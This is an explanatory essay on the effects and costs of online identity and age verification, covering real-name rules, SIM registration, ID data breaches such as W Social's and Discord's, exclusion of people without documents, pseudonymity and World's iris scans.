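Facebook has long required people to use the name they go by in everyday life. Randi Zuckerberg, then its marketing director, said in 2011 that people "behave a lot better when they have their real names down". Google+, a social network Google opened that year, had a similar rule and suspended accounts whose names looked invented. In 2012 YouTube, which Google owns, began urging people to comment under their full Google+ names, according to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*.

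There is little good evidence on how the rules affected behaviour. Cho and Kwon cite a comparison in which YouTube had more impolite comments than Facebook. But people mostly meet friends on Facebook and strangers on YouTube, which could explain the difference even if rules about names had no effect.

The companies relaxed their rules mainly because the rules shut people out. Google dropped its restrictions on names in July 2014 and acknowledged that they had excluded people who wanted to take part. That September, Facebook locked out hundreds of drag performers and others after one user reported their accounts as fake. Facebook apologised but kept its rule, and in 2015 it began to require more information from people who report a name and to let users explain special circumstances.

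Neither company checked most people's documents at sign-up, so reviewers largely had to judge whether a name looked real. A harasser using the false name John Miller would seldom attract attention, while a Native American woman with an unusual surname might have to send Facebook her documents. Such a rule gives most users some reason to be honest, but it is easiest to avoid for people who set out to abuse others under a false name.

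### China's registration rules

China goes further and links accounts to official identities, which may reduce some kinds of falsehood. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese platforms for investors that introduced real-name verification at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that had verified its users, relative to the one that had not yet done so. Verification may have deterred investors from spreading false tips because regulators could now find them.

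Piracy, by contrast, fell only briefly and rose in the long run, according to Li and Hui's study of more than 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums around June 2017, when the national rule took effect. Users may have been cautious at first and relaxed when they saw that nobody punished them, although the study's figures alone can't confirm that.

Measuring what people stopped saying is harder. King-wa Fu and colleagues followed users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, when an earlier registration rule took effect in 2012. They concluded that the rule might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects. Censors also delete such posts, and users who fear censorship may stay quiet whether or not they have registered. But the number of posts on the Korean portal also fell after its rule, in a democracy where people had much less to fear.

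The number of insults could fall because a bully has stopped or because a nurse no longer dares to call her hospital's managers liars, and it would be odd to count less criticism as better behaviour.

### Registered SIM cards in the Philippines

Other governments have hoped that identity rules would reduce fraud. After a wave of scam text messages, the Philippines made everyone register their SIM cards under an October 2022 law. By the end of July 2023, people had registered more than 100 million cards, and phone companies were deactivating the rest.

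The registration process was easy to fool. In September 2023 the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation told senators that it had registered a SIM card with a picture of a monkey's face. Supporters had hoped for a large fall in fraud, but scam messages continued, and the police recorded more cybercrime in 2023 than in 2022. Registration may still have prevented some scams. The increase may have happened because more people went online or reported crimes, and nobody knows how many scams there would have been without registration.

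Registration could still hinder bot operators, even if it catches few criminals. The Cambridge team cites photo ID rules as one reason phone verifications are expensive in Australia, and operators pay that price whether or not the police check the register. Weak checks, such as one that accepts a photo of a monkey, would not raise the price by much.

### Traceability, names and reputation

Traceability is most clearly useful after the harm has happened, because it gives the victim somebody to sue. It looks weak as a deterrent. The Korean results range from a modest fall in swearing to no fall at all. The effect probably depends on whether people expect anyone to act on the identity records, so registering every user would do little to deter insults if police investigated almost none of them.

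The effect of displaying a name depends on who is reading. In the Korean election data, people who showed a social media profile were less abusive, while people who showed their names on the German petition site were slightly more abusive. A name exposes a writer to the judgement of friends, colleagues and strangers, which restrains someone who expects disapproval and may encourage someone who expects praise.

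Stable reputations have the strongest case for improving discussion without exposing people's identities, but the evidence comes mainly from one site. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) examines a related measure, in which a website let readers see each user's past comments. Malicious comments fell, but so did every other kind of comment. Some people evidently prefer not to show their old comments, even under a pseudonym.

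A site may be able to make people more careful without identifying them. *Under watching eyes in news comment sections* describes an experiment in which an image of watching eyes beside the comments made women more self-aware when other commenters disagreed with the article or were divided about it. Greater self-awareness was associated with better comments. Such an image costs almost nothing and requires no user data, though regular visitors might soon stop noticing it.

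Nearly all this evidence concerns people who are cruel or careless, not bots. Bots can't be embarrassed by what they post. A fine may deter a bot's operator, but only if the identity record leads to the operator, and operators who rent identities leave other people's names on file. Reputation might be a better obstacle, because an account that has to earn trust over months is harder to replace. However, one operator can use a language model to build polite posting histories for a thousand accounts at once, while an honest newcomer has to build one by hand.

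## What does verification cost the people asked for it?

Most people who pass a verification check lose only a minute or two. The more serious harms fall on people whose data a company later publishes or loses, and on people who can't take the check or are afraid to. Designs that prove someone is a person without revealing who they are, such as personhood credentials and blind tokens, remove some of these harms but do almost nothing about others.

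### What W Social published

W Social, the Swedish network that checks its members' passports, published personal data about its verified users in plain text. The journalist Gavin Karlmeier reported this on 9 October 2026 on *Haken dran*, a podcast from the German technology publisher heise. *Public by Design* (Rossini, 2026) credits the discovery to an anonymous source and lists the data as legal names, nationalities and approximate dates of birth. Anyone could read the data online, and someone with a little technical skill could download it as a spreadsheet.

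According to *W Social* (Pallenberg, 2026), the company had been writing the details, which did not appear on members' profiles, into the public data store of its own moderation account since 17 September, and a third party already offered a tool for copying them. Pallenberg cites an analysis that found nearly 2,000 identifying details about more than 500 users, including the full legal names of some who had not used theirs on the network. He argues that the practice broke data protection law whether or not the most alarming figures were accurate.

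The German technology magazine 1E9 found 11,131 verification records in its own count on 25 October, published in *Öffentliche Daten und überschaubare Nutzerzahlen*. Of these, 2,452 contained a shortened name, which did not always reveal the full legal name, and 3,177, fewer than three in ten, contained a nationality and a year of birth.

Under W Social's *Terms of Use* (2026), each new user goes to W Identity, a legally separate company that asks for a phone number, an email address, a date of birth, a passport and a selfie. W Social then receives an account number, the country of the passport and the year of birth. According to the terms, W Social does not "collect, retain, or access" enough information to work out who its users are. 1E9 points out that the two companies share staff and an address, and that W Social still said on its website that people could be verified "as a human anonymously".

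According to Pallenberg, people signing up for W Social could share their name, which would become public, or withhold it. If they withheld it, W Social would receive only their nationality and year of birth, and would display their nationality and age group.

W Social confirmed that the records existed but denied a leak. It called them "public by design" because the network runs on an open protocol, and said users had consented and its terms covered the practice. It also complained of false accusations and mentioned a planned app that might display names and years of birth. According to heise online's *Personendaten aus Verifizierungsprozess öffentlich* (2026), W Social's position was that publishing the data was no mistake.

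W Social has a fair point about members who chose to show their names, since the sign-up screen told them the names would be public. Its case is much weaker for everyone else. The terms warn that posts and profile information are public, but W Social wrote the verification records itself, in a place few members would think to look. A year of birth is also more precise than an age group. If the records named people who had withheld their names, the sign-up screen does not cover that.

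Even a record without a name can identify someone. Suppose 100 of the members with published details are Danish, and their birth years are spread evenly over 50 years. Two accounts would then match each year. A violent man who knows his former wife is Danish and was born in 1981 would have two accounts to read through. Taking the records down now may not help her, because W Social concedes in its terms that it cannot guarantee the removal of anything that has spread to other services.

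Regulators have done little so far. The Bavarian data protection authority told 1E9 that the case was a matter for its Swedish counterpart and declined to judge it. It said, however, that a clause in the terms of use is not enough alone for valid consent, and that users must be able to see which data will become public and what others can do with them. It added that choosing an open protocol does not release a company from its duties. The Swedish authority had not answered 1E9's questions when the magazine published its article on 12 November.

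A personhood credential would have prevented this exposure. W Social needs to know that a member is a person over 18 with no other account there. A credential can prove all of that without giving the company nationalities or years of birth to publish.

### Documents sent to Discord

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had accessed data held by a company that handled its customer service. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that the data included photographs of government IDs from users who had appealed a decision about their age. Discord said the intruders may have seen the IDs of about 70,000 people. The intruders claimed far more, which Discord called false and part of an attempt to extort money.

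Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the leak affected roughly one in 3,000. The share was small because Discord asked for documents mainly from people who disputed its first estimate of their age. The same breach at a service that collected a passport from every user would have exposed far more people.

Automated face checks make mistakes, so a service that uses them needs a way for users to appeal, usually by sending an identity document to a member of staff. A company may therefore build up a store of passports in its customer service records even if it deletes every selfie within seconds.

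Deleting an ID scan after an hour also fails to protect it if a hacker has already copied it. Masnick, in *age assurance*, a collection of Techdirt posts, describes the breach that exposed the 153 million driving licences mentioned earlier. For more than a year, the hackers had a live feed of every ID the verification company scanned. Their database grew by 400,000 records on the day the news broke.

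Masnick concludes that no age check is safe. The best reply is from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy (KGI, 2026). The institute agrees that the most common systems are risky, because users must give a name, email, phone number or picture of their face and trust the company that receives it. But it finds that more protective methods exist and are becoming easier to get. For example, if an identity wallet sends a site only one signed fact about a user, a thief who breaks into the site can't steal a scan of that user's ID or face.

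Such a design reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to enrol people. A passport office already holds the data, so enrolling people there adds little risk, but a new company that collects passport or face data creates another store for thieves to attack.

### One company behind many sites

Users asked for proof usually deal with more than the site itself. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* introduces a study of age checks in three American states, two of which required them. The study, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, is the source of the earlier figure that one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify age.

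Georgia Tech's *Online Age Checks Create a Pointless Privacy Risk* reports that one of the world's leading providers collects face photographs and device fingerprints and shares them with other companies, which the researchers call "fourth parties". Device fingerprints are technical details that let a company recognise the same phone or computer again. Visitors may notice the name of the provider a site hired, but they have probably never heard of the companies that receive their data from it.

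When many sites use the same verification provider, that company can build a record of the sites a person visits. If Alice Moreau, the birdwatcher, proves her age to ten sites and each uses a different provider, each provider knows about one visit. If six of the ten share a provider, and it asks which site she wants to enter, it can link her face and driving licence to all six. She did not choose the provider, and if she distrusts it, her only option is to leave the site.

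The Supreme Court upheld the Texas age-check law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, reasoning that sites and the services they hire have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". That may be true of a company whose name users see. It is much less likely to be true of a fourth party, a company hired by one of those services, because it loses no customers when users it has never dealt with are unhappy.

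A large provider can afford better security than hundreds of small sites, and a regulator can inspect one company more easily than hundreds. But a large provider's store of documents is also a more valuable target for thieves. Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) calls such stores honeypots and predicts that hackers will always get into them.

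The Georgia Tech study found that most sites that should check visitors' ages did not, so the exposure is still smaller than it would be if they all complied. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had age verification laws in force in January 2026, and 16 of them explicitly call for government-issued ID. If those states fully enforced their laws, many more people would have to send documents to the same few companies.

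With blind signatures or zero-knowledge proofs, the issuer that signs Alice's tokens could serve every site on the web without learning which ones she visits. She still depends on the issuer, though. If most sites accept only one issuer and it refuses her, she is shut out of most sites.

### People who cannot pass

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from an estimate of 850 million a few years earlier. About half of them are children, and many of the adults live in places where few people use social media, so a platform that demanded documents today would turn away far fewer than 800 million. Roughly three billion people have no government-recognised digital identity to use online. Both figures will matter more as more people get online.

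Some people in rich countries lack identity documents too. A University of Maryland survey found that just over 1% of adult American citizens, about 2.6 million people, had no government-issued photo ID. Millions more had no current driving licence. York and Lalwani (2026) argue in *When No ID Means No Internet* that politicians wrongly present age checks as a small loss of privacy in exchange for children's safety, when people without ID may lose access to information altogether. Their publisher, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that age checks would also restrict access to lawful and even life-saving material (EFF, 2026).

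Migrants often have the wrong kind of papers. South Korea's real-name rule shut out many foreigners for this reason. W Social asks for a passport in its terms, but a refugee may be unable to get one from the government she fled. An undocumented worker may have a valid passport but not want a record of where he is.

People who have the right document can still fail verification. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. They recruited 3,991 people and compared results by age, gender, race and skin tone. Two products treated every group about equally. Another wrongly rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

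One of the products that treated people equally still wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, give or take 4.5 points, so a platform using it would turn away about 105 of every 1,000 honest people at the first attempt. Many would succeed on a second try with better light, but someone with an old photograph or a damaged licence would probably fail again.

A platform that compares each newcomer's face with everyone already enrolled also risks false matches. In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 face recognition programs and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Rates were generally higher for women than for men, for the oldest and youngest people, and for people born in West Africa, East Africa or East Asia. NIST recorded race or country of birth, not skin tone.

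A gap of that size matters a great deal if each person may have only one account. Suppose the software wrongly matches two people from one group once in a million comparisons, and it compares a newcomer with 10,000 earlier members of her group. She has a 1% chance of being wrongly told that she already has an account. If the error is ten times as common for another group, a newcomer from that group has a chance of nearly 10%. Some programs in NIST's test showed hardly any gap, so a platform can avoid much of this unfairness by choosing its software carefully. The technology has also improved since 2019.

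Disabled people face obstacles that average error rates do not show. A liveness check may ask users to centre their face in an oval on the screen, which a blind user cannot see, or to turn their head, which a user with a neck injury cannot do. Face software has also rejected people with facial differences because it did not detect a face. Each of these groups is small, so a product can fail nearly all of its members and still have high overall accuracy.

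Existing users are also at risk. This Week in Security's *Papers, please* points out that a company may ask people to verify themselves long after they opened an account and trusted it with their information. Someone locked out of a 15-year-old account may lose old photographs and her only contact details for friends, far more than someone turned away by a new forum would lose.

The usual response is to offer several ways to verify. A person without a passport could use a bank's confirmation, and one who cannot record a selfie could ask a friend to vouch for her. This helps a lot, but each extra method gives fraudsters another one to try, and platforms have an incentive to neglect methods that few customers use.

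A credential can hide its holder's name from every site, but that doesn't help people who lack the documents to get one. A scheme can include more people only by changing enrolment, for instance by accepting issuers that rely on vouching or on community organisations. The privacy does help people who have papers but are afraid to show them to a website.

### People who need a pseudonym

A link between their names and their posts can endanger some people. A gay man may live in one of the more than 60 countries that punish gay sex. A woman who has left a violent husband may want advice without him finding out where she lives, and a nurse who reports unsafe wards may lose her job. McLaughlin (2026), in *The ‘papers, please’ era of the internet will decimate your privacy*, contrasts such people with a football fan who has to send a passport photograph before celebrating a goal. The fan is annoyed,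 but someone who wants to criticise a powerful politician or describe an addiction has much more to fear from the same request.

Supporters of verification reply that other users need not see a verified user's real name. Under the Korean law, most sites let people keep their nicknames, and W Social offered the same choice. But this protects people only as long as the company and its staff keep the real names secret.

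Verified names would make it easier for a spy on a platform's staff to identify anonymous users. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said that a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, had looked up the details of more than 6,000 accounts. The family of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker whom a Saudi court sentenced to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical account, believes that the Saudi government identified him this way. Twitter's records held things such as email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, but no passports.

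There is good evidence that many people leave when a site asks for ID. Researchers gave different age checks to 1,635 adults they had invited to view R-rated material, which under-17s can see in American cinemas only with a parent or adult guardian. The experiment used deception, so participants probably behaved much as they would on a real site.

| Check | Share of participants who completed it |
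|---|---|
| Ticking a box to say they were adults | 99% |
| An estimate based on their email address | 86% |
| An estimate based on their face | 51% |
| A government ID | 23–27% |

In one study, about three quarters of the adults entitled to enter a site with R-rated material turned back when it asked for ID. In a follow-up survey, participants mentioned worries about privacy, surveillance and the security of their data. A social network would probably lose a smaller share of its members, because few people need R-rated material and the participants had no friends or history on the site.

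People who leave may go somewhere with no checks. David Lang and colleagues (2025) examined internet searches in American states that had passed age-check laws for pornography. Three months later, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor seem to be in another state, had risen by 24%. Pornhub complied in many states by blocking visitors altogether, so the fall reflects those blocks as well as reluctance to show ID.

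People support verification more in polls than in practice, and many apparently like the idea of checks that apply to others. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll that found Britons in favour of the Online Safety Act's age checks but unwilling to share their ID.

Evidence that people stay on a platform but say less is more limited, because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write. After the Korean law, the number of posts fell on the portal that researchers studied, and in the Weibo study, registration appeared to discourage some users from writing about politics. Neither study can distinguish whistleblowers from trolls among the people who fell silent.

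The strongest argument for verification is that abuse silences people too. A woman who receives rape threats from anonymous accounts may stop posting, and she might return if she could hear only from verified users. Verification would then silence some people while letting others speak again. That trade looks poor if verification means keeping names on file, because names have done little to restrain abusers. A filter based on proof of personhood would give her much of the benefit, since a man she blocked could not return under a new account.

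A credential that hides identity removes most of the danger to pseudonymous users. The platform would know each user only by a code, so a spy on its staff would find no names. But the platform would still hold users' posts and internet addresses, which can be enough to identify someone.

Frightened people may not trust such a credential. In the experiment with R-rated material, the share who showed government ID stayed between 23% and 27% whatever the site promised about handling the data. Most people cannot check a cryptographic proof, so they would have to take it on trust, like any other promise. They seem to judge a verification method by how intrusive it feels. Most were happy to give an email address, although companies typically estimate age from an email address by looking up where its owner has used it before.

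### Orders against World's iris scans

A site that accepts World ID learns neither the user's name nor her iris code, but this privacy doesn't extend to enrolment, when World scans her iris. Data protection authorities in many countries have acted against World, and nearly all their objections are about enrolment.

| Date | Authority | What it ordered | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | A halt of up to three months | Scans of minors, poor information, no way to withdraw consent |
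| March 2024 | Portugal's data protection authority | A halt of 90 days | Scans of minors, no way to delete data |
| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | An end to all scanning | Collection beyond what the purpose needed |
| December 2024 | Bavaria's data protection authority | A proper way to delete data, and the deletion of some earlier records | No sufficient legal basis for some of the data |
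| January 2025 | Brazil's data protection authority | An end to payment for scans | Payment may distort consent |
| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | Deletion of the data within seven days | No proper assessment of the risks, and consent in return for payment |
| October 2025 | The Philippines' privacy commission | An end to processing | Payment undermined consent |
| November 2025 | Thailand's authorities | An end to scanning, and deletion of 1.2 million people's data | Payment in cryptocurrency for scans |

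Several of these authorities objected to the cryptocurrency that World gave people for enrolling. Forty dollars means little to an engineer in San Francisco, but it may be a week's income for someone else, who will then ask fewer questions about what happens to their data. People also can't change their irises if the data is stolen, whereas Koreans could change a stolen registration number in rare cases.

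World has responded to some of the criticism by splitting the iris codes into pieces held by outside organisations. It appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that codes split this way count as anonymous under European law. If the courts agree, much of data protection law will not apply to the codes. A ruling in World's favour would not settle the complaints about paying poor people for scans or about scanning children, which are unrelated to storage.

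### Who can withdraw access

Verification that reliably identifies each person also makes a wrongful ban harder to escape. If a platform that checks only phone numbers bans Alice by mistake, she can come back with another number for a few cents. If the platform can recognise her as the same person, she can't come back unless she wins an appeal. If such a platform has a million members, wrongly bans one in 1,000 each year, and corrects half of those mistakes on appeal, it shuts out another 500 innocent people every year, or 5,000 over ten years. The better the check keeps out spammers, the more a mistake harms an honest member, so the platform would need much better appeals than most platforms offer now.

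If Alice has a different code name on each site, a ban from the forum does not affect her account on the chess site. The issuer of her credential has more power than either site, because it can refuse to renew the credential and so shut her out of every site that accepts no other.

Some governments have denied people valid identity documents. In February 2023, Nicaragua stripped more than 300 critics of their citizenship. That September, Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusians abroad had to either go home, where some risked arrest, or let their passports expire. A Belarusian journalist in Warsaw whose passport has expired may be unable to join a network that accepts only passports, even though nobody doubts that she is a real person.

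Hiding her identity from the network would not stop the Belarusian state from cutting off everyone who stayed abroad, since the state could do that without knowing what she writes there. But if it could not connect a post with her credential, it could not single her out for punishment over that post.

Her best protection is a second issuer. Poland could issue her a credential as a resident, or a journalists' association could vouch for her. This is partly why Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers. With several issuers, some people could open duplicate accounts, but no single government or company could decide alone who may speak online.
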